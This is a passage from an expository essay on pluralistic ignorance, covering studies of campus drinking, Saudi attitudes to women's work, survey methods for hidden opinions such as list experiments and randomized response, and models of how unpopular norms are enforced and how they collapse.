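In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published a study of how comfortable Princeton students felt with drinking on campus. Students from all four years rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. They also overestimated how uniform other students' views were.

*Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes how men's own attitudes moved over time toward the position they mistakenly attributed to the average student. Both men and women who believed their views differed from the norm showed signs of alienation from the university and from other students. If men's views had kept moving, a later survey could have found that men really did endorse a drinking norm that had begun as a mistake.

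The gap between students' own comfort with drinking and the comfort they attributed to others was not always large. When Schroeder and Prentice surveyed new students, the students rated their own comfort at 6.98 on average and the average student's comfort at 7.76, on a scale from 1 to 11. Both figures are above the midpoint, so they do not show that most students rejected the norm.

An earlier study by Perkins and Berkowitz comes closer to the strict definition. Almost two-thirds of the students surveyed chose the statement that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it does not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 percent chose one of two more permissive statements, but more than 60 percent thought one of those statements described the general campus attitude. Some students may have taken "campus attitude" to mean the attitude of the most visible drinkers, in which case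 they could have been right.

Schroeder and Prentice also tested whether correcting the mistake would reduce drinking. Soon after arriving at Princeton, 452 first-year students watched a short video of campus social scenes and then talked for 20 minutes in one of two kinds of group. In one kind, an older student described how students misjudge one another's comfort with drinking and asked why this might happen. In the other, students discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, 143 of them reported how much they drank. Those who had learned about the misjudgment averaged about 3 drinks a week, and the others averaged about 5. About a fifth of each group did not drink.

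Surprisingly, the two groups gave similar estimates of how comfortable the average student was with drinking. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that the discussion weakened the norm without changing those estimates. Students may still have thought their classmates were fairly comfortable, but they had learned that many had doubts, and a norm has less influence once people know that support for it is not unanimous.

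This evidence is fragile. The difference in drinking was borderline statistically significant, and the students attended with others from their residential group. If they also drank together, their answers were not fully independent, and the result is weaker than it looks. Every student took part in some discussion, so the study also cannot show how much they would have drunk without one.

The men's answers also departed from the earlier pattern. Their own comfort barely changed, from 7.15 to 7.05, while their estimate of the average student's comfort fell from 7.87 to 7.12. The gap narrowed because men revised their view of others. Campus programs that try to correct students' beliefs have also sometimes failed. *A Close Look at Why One Social Norms Campaign Did Not Reduce Student Drinking* examines one such case.

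### Married men in Riyadh

Saudi men customarily decide whether the women in their families work outside the home, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. The law required a male guardian's permission until 2011, and many employers kept asking for it after that. In 2017, fewer than 15 percent of Saudi women aged 15 and over had jobs.

That October, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh, and 87 percent supported women's right to work outside the home. The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same area, and on average each knew about half of the others. They answered the question on their phones, along with others about unemployment insurance and the minimum wage. On average, they guessed that 63 percent of the others in their group supported the right, even though the closest guess in each group won a $20 prize.

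The researchers then showed a random half of the men how many in their group had agreed. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched Saudi women with jobs. Interviewers phoned the men again three to five months later, and the follow-up comparison includes 381 of them.

| Outcome | Men not told the true figure | Men told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
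| Signed wife up for the job service | 23 percent | 32 percent |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6 percent | 16 percent |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1 percent | 6 percent |
| Wife had a job outside the home | 7 percent | 9 percent |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65 percent | 76 percent |
| Average guess of neighbors' support for women's work | 44 percent | 57 percent |

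All these differences were statistically significant except the one in employment. But the numbers of women were small, with the interview figures corresponding to about 2 wives in one group and 11 in the other. All the later results also rely on what husbands said.

The correction seems to have worked by changing what men expected others to think. Among men who had guessed too low or exactly right, it raised sign-ups from 21 to 34 percent. Among those who had guessed too high, sign-ups went from 31 to 28 percent. That drop could easily be due to chance, and so could the contrast between the two groups. It is also hard to tell how much of the later job-hunting came from the men's new beliefs and how much from the job service, which sent weekly lists of vacancies to those who had signed up.

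The follow-up also makes the Saudi case look more like pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense. In the hotel, the average man knew that most of the others supported women's work. But when interviewers asked about the whole neighborhood, the men who had not seen the true figure guessed on average that fewer than half would agree.

A second experiment, in early 2020, tested the correction on women. A Saudi survey company offered 291 women a day's work as interviewers. They could phone people from home for 200 riyals or interview people in shopping malls for 240 riyals plus travel costs. The company told all the women that it supported the government's policy of encouraging women to work, and it told a random half that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. Hearing the survey result raised the share who chose the mall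 job from 18 to 33 percent, and the share who turned up for it from 15 to 27 percent. The attendance figures come from company records, so they are stronger evidence than husbands' reports, although a single day's work may be easier to accept than a permanent job.

Another survey suggests that men misjudge each other's views partly because they rarely discuss them. Of 703 married men, 59 percent said they rarely or very rarely discussed with male friends and relatives whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Those who discussed it very rarely underestimated other men's support by about 40 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for those who discussed it very often. Bursztyn and colleagues note that men may also avoid the subject because they expect disapproval, and the spiral of silence theory predicts effects in both directions.

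### Students who expected children to suffer

A similar correction did much less at a university in the same city. *A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) surveyed 477 students at King Saud University three times. Like the men in the hotel, the students overwhelmingly supported women's right to work outside the home and underestimated how many others did. But only 14 percent of the men and 23 percent of the women disagreed that family life suffers when a mother works full-time, and few disagreed that a preschool child is likely to suffer if the mother works. Students who misjudged support for working mothers mostly overestimated it.

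In the third survey, half the students saw the true level of support for women working outside the home or in partly segregated workplaces. This did not change their own views or their expectations of having a job at 25 or 30. The only clear change was in their guesses about the men at the university. Students who had not seen the true figures guessed that 29 percent of the men rejected the idea that preschool children suffer, while those who had seen them guessed 21 percent. Alkhuzam and colleagues treat this as a harmful side effect, but the true figure had been 24 percent in the first survey, so the correction made these guesses more pessimistic but no less accurate.

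The correction may have had a larger effect on the men in the hotel because they faced fewer other obstacles. About 65 percent of their wives already had jobs, mostly at home, so many couples had presumably found a way to combine work with family life. Most of the students were unmarried and were predicting their own lives years ahead, just after answering questions about whether children suffer. Alkhuzam and colleagues say the effect in the hotel study came mainly from men without children. Bursztyn and colleagues found no striking pattern of this kind, although some effects seemed weaker for parents.

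Corrections may also wear off. Alkhuzam and colleagues cite a review that found larger effects immediately after a correction than later on.

### No hidden majority in Bangladesh

In rural northwest Bangladesh, people's private views were closer to the restrictive norm. In *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change*, Iversen, Barooah and colleagues questioned husbands and wives from 903 households in 50 villages. More than 90 percent approved of the wife earning money at home, but far fewer approved of her working elsewhere.

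| Work by the wife | Wives who approve | Husbands who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Any work outside the home, such as in a garment factory | 45 percent | 41 percent |
| Running a business outside the home | 32 percent | 27 percent |
| Selling fish in a local market | 21 percent | 17 percent |

The researchers also paid people for correctly guessing the most common answer in their village. For work outside the home in general, 63 percent of the women guessed that other women would mostly approve. The people who approved were the most likely to expect others to approve, a tendency psychologists call false consensus. Iversen and colleagues conclude that correcting beliefs would help little in these villages. They did not test a correction, but learning the truth might well discourage the people who favored women's work, because fewer others agreed with them than they thought.

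The Bangladeshi results may differ from the Saudi ones partly because the surveys asked different questions. The Saudi surveys asked whether women in general should be allowed to work outside the home, while the Bangladeshi survey asked people about the wife in their own household and named particular kinds of work. A man can believe that women should be free to work and still not want his wife to sell fish in a market. Among the Saudi men surveyed in the hotel, 87 percent supported women's right to work, but only 32 percent of those who learned this signed their wives up for the job service.

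### When the truth is enough

A simple example shows whose decisions a correction can change. Suppose a family gains *b* from the wife working outside the home, after childcare and other costs, and expects to lose 10 times the share of other people who disapprove. If *m* is the share it believes approve, she takes a job when

*b* > 10(1 − *m*).

With the average guess in the hotel, *m* is 0.63 and the expected loss is 3.7. With the true figure of 0.87, the expected loss is 1.3. Learning the true figure therefore changes the decision only for families whose gain is between 1.3 and 3.7. If childcare costs push *b* below zero, as they might for some of the students, even unanimous approval doesn't change the decision. And in a village where people believe that half approve but only 40 percent do, learning the true figure raises the expected loss from 5 to 6 and makes women's work less likely.

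A Saudi husband who learns that his neighbors approve of women's work can act on this by himself, because he has less disapproval to fear even if none of their wives has a job. Parents in the foot-binding example who learned that most families privately disliked binding would still have had reason to bind their daughters' feet for as long as those families insisted on brides with bound feet. Learning what other families thought would have been enough only where parents had overestimated that demand.

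## How private rejection of a norm is measured

Correcting people's beliefs about their neighbors helps only if the correction is true. If the men in Riyadh told researchers what they thought sounded modern, fewer than 87 percent really supported women's right to work, and the men who guessed low may have been right. The same doubt applies to any claim that people secretly rejected a norm. Someone who hides a view acts like someone who does not hold it, so researchers must get people to disclose the view and then decide whether to believe them.

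### Why people misreport their views

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort their answers only when four conditions hold. They have in mind someone who might judge them, think this person could learn their answer, believe they know which answer the person prefers, and expect bad consequences if they give a different one. The person or group they have in mind may be the interviewer, a spouse within earshot, the neighbors, the government, or the respondents themselves.

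The direction of the error depends on whose opinion respondents are thinking about. A Saudi man who wants to impress researchers may overstate his support for women's work, while one who fears his neighbors may understate it. If a survey includes equal numbers of both, its estimate of total support can be right even though many of the answers are false.

Anonymous surveys address the second condition by making it hard for anyone to learn who said what. In the Riyadh hotel, Bursztyn and colleagues turned every other chair to face the back of the room so that neighbors could not see one another's phones. The men gave only the last three digits of their phone numbers with their answers, which let the researchers match the answers to later interviews without knowing names. Such precautions help only if people trust them, and they cannot uncover a view that a man does not want to admit to himself.

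### List experiments and randomized response

A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the researcher. To estimate how many villagers want a custom to end, for example, researchers divide them into two groups at random. People in the first group see four harmless statements, such as "I own a radio", and report how many are true of them without saying which. People in the second group do the same with those four statements and a fifth, "I would like this custom to end". If the first group reports 2.1 on average and the second 2.5, the fifth statement has raised the average by 0.4. It can add only 0 or 1 to anyone's count, so about 40 percent of the villagers want the custom to end.

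This calculation assumes that people count the sensitive statement honestly and that its presence does not change how they count the others. People to whom all five statements apply may underreport, because a count of five reveals that the sensitive one applies to them. If 5 percent of the second group report four for this reason, the group's average falls to 2.45 and the estimate to 35 percent.

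The greater problem is imprecision. Only half the sample sees the sensitive statement, and chance differences between the groups in who owns a radio can easily outweigh it. With *N* people split evenly, the variance of the estimate is

[*π*(1 − *π*) + 4*V* + 4*C*] / (*N* − 1),

where *π* is the true share who hold the view, *V* is the variance of the harmless counts, and *C* is the covariance between those counts and the view. In the experiments that Blair and colleagues collected, *V* averaged 0.75 and *C* averaged 0.025. If the village study had 200 participants and typical items, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 25 points. The true figure could then plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 65 percent, so the researchers could not say whether opponents of the custom were a small minority or a clear majority.

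Randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance to keep each person's opinion private. In one later version, each person asked whether they want a custom to end rolls a die in private, says "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, and answers truthfully on any other number. If 40 percent want the custom to end, about 43 percent will say "yes" (1/6 + 4/6 × 0.4). Researchers can work back from 43 percent to 40, but they cannot tell whether a particular person said "yes" because of the die.

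This method depends on people following the die. Someone who rolls a one may still refuse to say "yes" for fear of looking like a dissenter. If a quarter of those who roll a one do this, the estimate falls from 40 to about 34 percent.

The table gives approximate margins of error when the true share is 40 percent and everyone follows the instructions.

| People surveyed | Direct question | Randomized response | List experiment |
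|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±7 points | ±10 points | ±25 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±5 points | ±11 points |
| 2,000 | ±2 points | ±3 points | ±8 points |

Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment needs about 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. Giving everyone two different lists, with the sensitive statement on one of them, roughly halves the variance, but a direct question can still be more accurate even if some people lie. According to the article's errata, a standard list experiment with 1,000 people is the better choice only if lying would shift the result of the direct question by more than 5.6 points. Of the 264 experiments they analyzed, 98 were probably so small that a direct question would have been more accurate.

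Comparing a list experiment with a direct question can reveal what people are ashamed of. In a survey after Kenya's 2007 election, the two methods gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a politician. But the list experiment gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had voted for someone because of the money. Respondents seem to have been more willing to admit taking the money than to admit letting it decide their vote.

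### Guesses, choices and reaction times

To show that people misjudge a norm, researchers also need to know what those people think others believe. Paying for accurate guesses gives participants a reason to think about the question instead of saying whatever suits them. But the payment usually depends on how others answered, not on what they really think, so a man who expects his neighbors to lie to the researchers has a reason to guess the false answer. Bursztyn and colleagues checked whether this affected their results by also asking Saudi men about others' true opinions, and got almost the same guesses.

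Careless guesses can also look like pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 87 percent of people support a change, two-thirds of respondents know this, and the rest have no idea and answer 50 percent. The average guess is then about 75 percent, which is below actual support even though nobody wrongly believes that most people oppose the change.

The wording of the question matters as well. In Bangladesh, Iversen and colleagues asked villagers to guess the most common answer, not the share who gave it. About 21 percent of the women approved of selling fish in a market, and about 20 percent guessed that most women in their village would approve. Unless villages differed widely, a good many of these guesses were wrong, because hardly any women would have guessed approval if they had all known that only about a fifth approved. Iversen and colleagues nevertheless count the guesses as fairly accurate because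 the two percentages are close.

Researchers can also test whether people will give something up for the view they profess, as when men in Riyadh passed up a $5 gift card to sign their wives up for a job service. This makes empty claims less likely, but a man who supports women's right to work may still take the gift card because his wife does not want a job. If neighbors will eventually see the result, his choice also shows what he is willing to do under the norm, which may differ from what he thinks of it.

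The implicit association test, which Efferson and colleagues used to study genital cutting in Gezira, Sudan, measures people's associations without asking for their opinions. In its usual form, people sort words or pictures as quickly as they can, and researchers compare their speed when a group is paired with good things and when it is paired with bad things. The results are harder to fake than survey answers, but they may not reflect what a person endorses. A woman who has heard all her life that uncut girls are unclean may quickly associate them with bad things and still want cutting to end. The scores also have no natural point where approval turns into rejection, so the Gezira scores could not show what share of people privately rejected cutting.

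### How much people exaggerate

The main objection to research on hidden opinion is that people may tell researchers what sounds progressive. If so, the gap between private and perceived opinion is partly an illusion, and people's low estimates of others' support for progressive views may be closer to the truth than their answers about themselves. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, concede this possibility for strongly stigmatized topics. They note that most of the research, including their own review, treats people's answers about themselves as true.

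Blair and colleagues estimated the error in each experiment by subtracting the list estimate from the direct answer. They included only topics on which the original researchers had expected people to overstate or understate something.

| Subject | Expected error | Average difference | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for an authoritarian government | overstated | +14 points | 21 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian government | understated | −8 points | 13 |
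| Vote buying | understated | −8 points | 19 |
| Having voted | overstated | +7 points | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | understated | +4 points | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | understated | −1 point | 12 |
| All subjects | overstated | +12 points | 68 |
| All subjects | understated | −4 points | 196 |

The average error in answers to direct questions could be zero for having voted and for both kinds of prejudice. The results on prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who suggest that people may have reported their real views, or that the lists may not have hidden their answers well enough. If lists don't hide answers well enough, comparing them with direct questions will underestimate the error.

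When researchers can check answers against records, they sometimes find larger errors. Blair and colleagues cite a review in which 30 to 70 percent of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it. These figures are about behavior, however, and researchers have no records to check opinions against. The list experiments may also be a biased sample, because several scholars told Blair and colleagues that they had not tried to publish experiments that "found nothing".

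A simple calculation shows how much lying it would take to explain away a gap. When people overstate support,

exaggeration = share who really disagree × share of them who pretend to agree.

In the Riyadh hotel, 87 percent of the men expressed support, and the average guess was 63 percent. If that guess was correct, 37 percent of the men disagreed, and about two-thirds of those must have pretended to agree. On subjects where researchers expected overstatement, the average exaggeration was 12 points. If the men exaggerated by that much, true support was 75 percent, and they still underestimated it.

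Bursztyn and colleagues also ran a list experiment within a national online survey of about 1,500 Saudi men. It estimated support for women's right to work at 80 percent, compared with 82 percent when they asked directly. This makes massive lying unlikely but doesn't rule out modest exaggeration, because with typical items a list experiment of this size would have a margin of error of about 9 points. Men may also have seen support as the officially approved answer, since the government was encouraging women to work. People overstated their support for authoritarian governments more than anything else in the table.

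### How widespread misjudgment is

Bursztyn and Yang reviewed 81 papers in which people answered 434 questions estimating things about others, including their opinions, behavior and income. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within half a standard deviation of the true value. Only about a fifth of the questions were answered correctly by more than half of the respondents.

Carelessness alone does not explain the pattern. On almost half of the questions, at least 2.5 times as many people erred in one direction as in the other. This imbalance depended little on how close the true value was to the end of the scale, and people made errors of similar size whether or not researchers paid them for accuracy.

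However, much of this evidence has no bearing on hidden opinions. For example, more than eleven Americans overestimated the share of immigrants in the country for every one who underestimated it, but nobody was concealing the true number. People were also more accurate about their own group than about others, which matters because a norm depends mainly on what people expect of their own group, though this finding comes from only a few papers, mostly on American politics. Bursztyn and Yang add that researchers may be more likely to publish a study if it finds a misperception.

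The broadest single survey covered nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Interviewers asked people whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 others in their country would do so. Worldwide, 69 percent said they were willing to contribute, but people expected only 43 percent of others to be. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports these figures and tests whether AI systems can predict such gaps.

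Guesses of 50 percent from people who were unsure cannot explain this gap, because the average guess was below 50. Exaggeration could explain all of it only if almost half of the people who were unwilling to pay said they were willing. If exaggeration raised the share who said they were willing by 12 points, it would explain about half the gap.

These answers may overstate people's willingness to pay, however, because the payment was hypothetical and people answered an interviewer by phone or face to face. In a check in the United States, people who said they would contribute gave about 1.4 times as much to a climate charity as those who said they would not. The answers therefore predict actual giving to some extent, but this does not show that 69 percent would pay every month for years.

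People may also have guessed how many others would actually pay rather than how many would say they would, in which case 43 percent could be a reasonable forecast. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* describes a study of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States that compared support, behavior and assumptions about others' behavior. One of the researchers said the gap was not due to "ignorance or bias".

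Politicians, who have professional reasons to know public opinion, gave similarly low estimates. In *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues found that 1,599 German politicians underestimated the public's willingness to give 1 percent of income. But this study also compared the guesses with what people said in surveys, so the same objection applies.

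### What can be known about the dead

Historians of foot-binding have to rely on what people wrote, what survivors remembered and what families did. Chinese critics attacked the custom for centuries. In the thirteenth century the scholar Che Ruoshui complained that it made small, innocent children suffer. In the early nineteenth century Li Ruzhen mocked it in a novel in which a male merchant has his feet bound in a country ruled by women. In 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei petitioned the emperor to ban it.

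These writings show that people could reject foot-binding, but not how many did. Educated men wrote them, whereas mothers usually did the binding, and few village mothers could have kept a diary or written a petition. Doolittle, the missionary who reported such doubts in 1865, was an outsider and gave no idea how many people shared them. The evidence on dueling is better because the men who fought could write. Hamilton did, but his statement shows only his own views.

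Joining a pledge society against foot-binding is better evidence of private rejection than a stated opinion, because members risked their children's chances of a good match. But they joined after hearing the campaigners' arguments, so we can't tell from membership figures whether members already disliked the practice or the campaign changed their minds.

The late interviews may overstate how many women privately rejected foot-binding. The 44 percent of Sichuan women who told Gates they had resisted may have done so because their feet hurt, whatever they thought of the custom. They were also speaking decades after the authorities had condemned foot-binding, and may have remembered resisting because it had become respectable.

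The speed with which foot-binding ended is also weak evidence that families had long disliked it. Families who approved of binding might have stopped just as fast once thread became cheap or soldiers approached. It is circular to infer dislike from the quick end and then explain the quick end by that dislike. To avoid this, historians would need evidence of what mothers thought before the campaigns began.

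## Why people enforce norms they reject, and how such norms collapse

Breaking a norm that most people privately reject can still be dangerous, because those same people may punish whoever breaks it. Fear of punishment explains why people obey such a norm, but not who punishes violators. Criticizing or shunning a neighbor takes effort and makes enemies, and someone who dislikes a norm should be glad to see it broken.

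### Punishment can sustain almost anything

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows that almost any behavior can be stable if people punish both those who break a norm and those who fail to punish.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of ten has a norm that does nobody any good. When one member punishes another, the punisher loses 1 point and the target loses 3. Someone who breaks the norm loses 27 points if the other nine all punish him, so he is better off obeying if that loses him less than 27. A member who obeys but declines to punish him saves 1 point, then loses 24 when the remaining eight punish her. Nobody gains by acting differently alone, and while everyone obeys, the threat remains in place without anyone having to punish.

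Without the penalty for failing to punish, the norm would be much less stable. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishment is a public good, so people can benefit from it while leaving others to do the punishing. The argument also requires people to notice who failed to punish, which is easier in a village than in a city. And it shows how a useless norm could last, but not how a group would come to have one.

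*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people use punishment this way. The experiment put 232 students at an Australian university into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every student received 30 tokens and could put up to 20 into a common fund. In the wasteful version of the game, each token put in returned 0.2 tokens to each of the four members, so the group lost a fifth of what it contributed. In half the groups, students could also spend a token to deduct 3 tokens from another member.

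Contributions to the wasteful fund averaged 0.7 tokens a round without punishment and 3.4 with it. In another version, where contributions neither helped nor hurt the group as a whole, the averages were 1.6 and 5.6. High contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors received most of it.

The extra contributions to the wasteful fund cost each student only about 11 tokens over the whole game. Punishment cost more, about 39 tokens per student in the first 19 rounds, because the average group spent 39 tokens on it and each token spent destroyed 4 in all. A few harsh groups account for much of this loss, since the median group spent only 12 tokens on punishment.

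These students were probably not enforcing a norm they rejected. Each contribution benefited the other three members at the giver's expense, and students who punished mostly said they did so for fairness or to increase contributions. The researchers also paid 115 other people to guess how most participants would rate each possible contribution, and more than half guessed that contributing nothing would be rated very inappropriate. The students seem to have valued generosity without considering what it cost the group. Abbink and colleagues compare this to exchanging Christmas presents. Rewards can also sustain such a norm. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020) found that wasteful contributions also rise when participants can reward one another.

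### Enforcing a norm to look sincere

People may enforce a norm they reject in order to hide that they reject it. In a witch hunt, the accused could save themselves by accusing others, which made their own confessions more believable and their neighbors more afraid. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) argue in *The Emperor's Dilemma* that this pattern is common. True believers want others to believe in the norm, not just follow it, so people who conform out of fear worry about being found out. Criticizing someone who breaks the norm is an easy way to look sincere, but it adds to the pressure that made the critic conform.

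The three sociologists built a computer model to find out whether a norm that almost everyone rejects could spread this way. It contains 1,000 simulated people on a grid, each with eight neighbors. Five are believers, who always follow the norm and press their neighbors to follow it too. The other 995 reject it, with a strength of conviction *S* between 0 and 0.38. Let *p* be the share of a person's neighbors who are enforcing the norm, minus the share who are pressing people to break it. Someone who rejects the norm obeys it when

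*p* > *S*,

and also enforces it when

*p* > *S* + 0.125.

The extra 0.125 is the cost of enforcement, and equals one neighbor in eight.

Suppose three of a woman's eight neighbors are believers. Then *p* is 0.375, and she enforces the norm if her conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two-thirds of those who reject it. Once she and a few others near the believers start enforcing it, people farther away with no believers as neighbors also have three neighbors who enforce the norm. It can spread through the whole population this way. The believers can then stop enforcing it, because people who reject it now enforce it.

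The norm spread only when the five believers lived close together, because believers scattered at random could not put enough pressure on anyone. It also failed to spread when everyone could observe everyone else, because five enforcers in a thousand were too few to matter. Long-distance ties got in the way as well. Replacing more than about a tenth of the ties between neighbors with random ones left too little overlap between neighborhoods for the pressure to pass from one to the next.

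The model therefore suggests that unpopular norms do best in close-knit communities, where people judge general opinion by a few neighbors. Centola and colleagues mention some evidence against this. James Kitts studied five vegetarian housing cooperatives and found that close local ties gave residents a more accurate picture of the norm, because people told their friends when they had broken the rules, which nobody in the model does.

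In another version of the model, people who had enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it, and this caused the norm to collapse. The converts had enforced it to look sincere, but they no longer had any disbelief to hide, and their convictions were too weak to make them enforce it for its own sake. The pressure on everyone else fell until about two-thirds of the population were breaking the norm. The result depends on the converts' convictions being weak, since zealous converts would have gone back to enforcing the norm once they saw people breaking it.

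### Experiments with wine and a nonsense essay

Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, looked for this behavior in real people. They had 52 students taste three samples of nonalcoholic wine, A, B and C. All three came from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to C. Each student believed that five others were tasting the same wines, but a computer generated the others' answers. Four simulated tasters gave A high marks and rated B lower than the wine with vinegar. The student rated the wines next. Then the fifth simulated taster disagreed with the group by giving A and B the same mark. Finally, the students graded the other tasters' skill. Half knew that everyone would see their grades, and the rest believed their grades were anonymous.

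Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 went along with the group and rated B below A. When grading publicly, these students gave the dissenter lower grades than the four tasters who had agreed with one another, but when grading anonymously, they gave the dissenter higher grades. Students who had not gone along with the group favored the dissenter in both conditions.

In a second experiment, 76 students read part of an essay that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. The researchers told them it was by a Harvard philosophy professor. Students who rated it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it an average of 2.7 on a scale where an A is 4, while those who rated it privately gave it 1.6. Students who had praised the essay graded its one critic lower than its admirers when others could see the grades, but about the same when the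 grades were private.

Enforcing a norm also seems to make people look sincere. In a third experiment, 45 students read about someone who had praised the same essay in a group discussion. Students who learned that this person had also given a critic of the essay a low score for competence guessed that the person's private opinion of the essay was 7.7 on a 10-point scale. Those who learned that the person had given everyone the same score guessed 6.3. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan infer from this argument that a norm will have enforcers for as long as the group has insecure members.

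These experiments were small, and grading a stranger had no consequences for the students. Some of the 27 students who rated B below A may have been sincere, since 11 others rated B above A although nobody had urged them to. A mistaken opinion about wine is also very different from a custom that injures people.

The effect may also require some doubt about who is right. In a pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar and gave a normal one low marks, but the students still rated the normal wine higher. False enforcement may therefore be more likely among people with vague misgivings about a custom than among those who are sure it is wrong, unless the penalties for dissent are much harsher than a bad grade from a stranger.

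### How a small change can bring down a norm

In Hans Christian Andersen's story, a crowd admires an emperor's imaginary clothes until a child laughs at him. The pretense collapses because nobody punishes the child. If the crowd punished the child, people would keep pretending until enough others dissented to make speaking up safe.

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this idea to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. People who come to dislike their government hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak. A government that seems secure can therefore lose its support after a minor event makes the opposition look slightly stronger.

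In one of his examples, ten people have thresholds for joining a protest of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent of the group. The first person protests whatever the others do, but one protester is only 10 percent of the group, so no one else joins.

Now suppose an incident, such as an insult from an official, lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10. She joins, and the share of people protesting rises to 20 percent, which brings in the third person. The share is then 30 percent, which brings in the fourth, and so on until nine people are protesting. Only the person with a threshold of 100 percent stays at home.

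The two groups are almost identical, with average thresholds of 47 and 46 percent, and even a poll in which everyone answered honestly about the government might not reveal a difference between them. A much larger change in someone else's threshold could have had no effect. If the tenth person's had fallen from 100 to 20, the protest would still have stopped at one person. The essay *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) compares this to two identical sparks, one of which sputters while the other starts a prairie fire.

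### Eastern Europe in 1989

In 1989, communist governments across Eastern Europe lost power within months of one another. In East Germany, the weekly marches in Leipzig grew from a few thousand people in September to several hundred thousand by early November, and the Berlin Wall opened on November 9. According to *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Kuran and the political scientist Susanne Lohmann both used thresholds to explain these uprisings and stressed how little people in an authoritarian state know about one another's beliefs. The marches showed East Germans how many others were willing to turn out, which they could not learn from official newspapers.

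The collapse surprised both the participants and the officials who were supposed to prevent it. The outcome depended on everyone's threshold for joining, and a marcher knew at most her own. She may not have known even that, since it is hard to predict whether you will join a crowd before one forms. Afterward, people who had supported the government had good reason to say they had always opposed it, which makes the revolution look more predictable than it was.

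This also makes the theory hard to test. If the outcome depends on tiny differences that nobody can measure beforehand, the theory can explain a revolution or the absence of one equally well.

Some historians give the crowds less credit. Stephen Kotkin argues in *Uncivil Society* that 1989 was mainly an implosion of the communist establishment, and he compares East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that ended in a bank run. The New York Review of Books praised the book's account of why communism failed but called this argument "stridently revisionist". Kotkin's comparison challenges Kuran less than it seems to, because people in a bank run withdraw their money when they see others doing so. If officials deserted the government in that way, they had thresholds too, and the dispute is about whether the officials' thresholds mattered more than the marchers'.

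The danger of protesting also fell for everyone at once, which is a bigger problem for the idea that a chance event set off the collapse. The Soviet Union had sent troops to crush reform in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968, but it did not do so in 1989. If every threshold in the example falls by 10 points, all ten people end up protesting without any special incident. As with foot-binding and dueling, we can't tell what caused the collapse from how fast it happened.

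### How large a minority has to be

In experiments, researchers can choose the payoffs and add dissenters. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with ten online groups of about 20 to 30 people. Participants met in pairs and earned money if they both gave a pictured face the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced people who insisted on a different one. When they made up about 25 percent of the group, the others switched to the new name, but smaller minorities failed to change it.

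People who want to match their next partner should use the name that most people use, but they have to judge which name that is from a few meetings. This is why a quarter of a group can win over the rest. Suppose 25 percent of a large group always use the new name, and the others use whichever name most of their last five partners used. By chance, about 10 percent of the others will have met at least three of the committed people in their last five meetings, and will switch. The share using the new name is then 33 percent, so about 20 percent of the others will soon have heard it from most of their recent partners. This continues until everyone uses the new name.

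If only 15 percent insist on the new name, the process stalls when about 5 percent of the others have adopted it. The tipping point in this example is between 15 and 25 percent and would change if people remembered more of their meetings.

*Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports experiments in which participants lost money if they did not conform. Their preferences gradually changed until the group would have been better off with a different choice, but many groups kept the old one. This happened even when participants set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would change in 96 percent of cases.

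The two experiments differ mainly in who had to go first. In the naming game, the researchers supplied a minority who would never give in, and the others had no reason to prefer the old name once enough partners had stopped using it. In the later experiment, ordinary participants had to start the change at a loss to themselves and trust others to follow, like the early members of the foot-binding pledge. Most campaigns against a harmful custom face this difficulty, because they can't count on a quarter of the population to defy it whatever happens.

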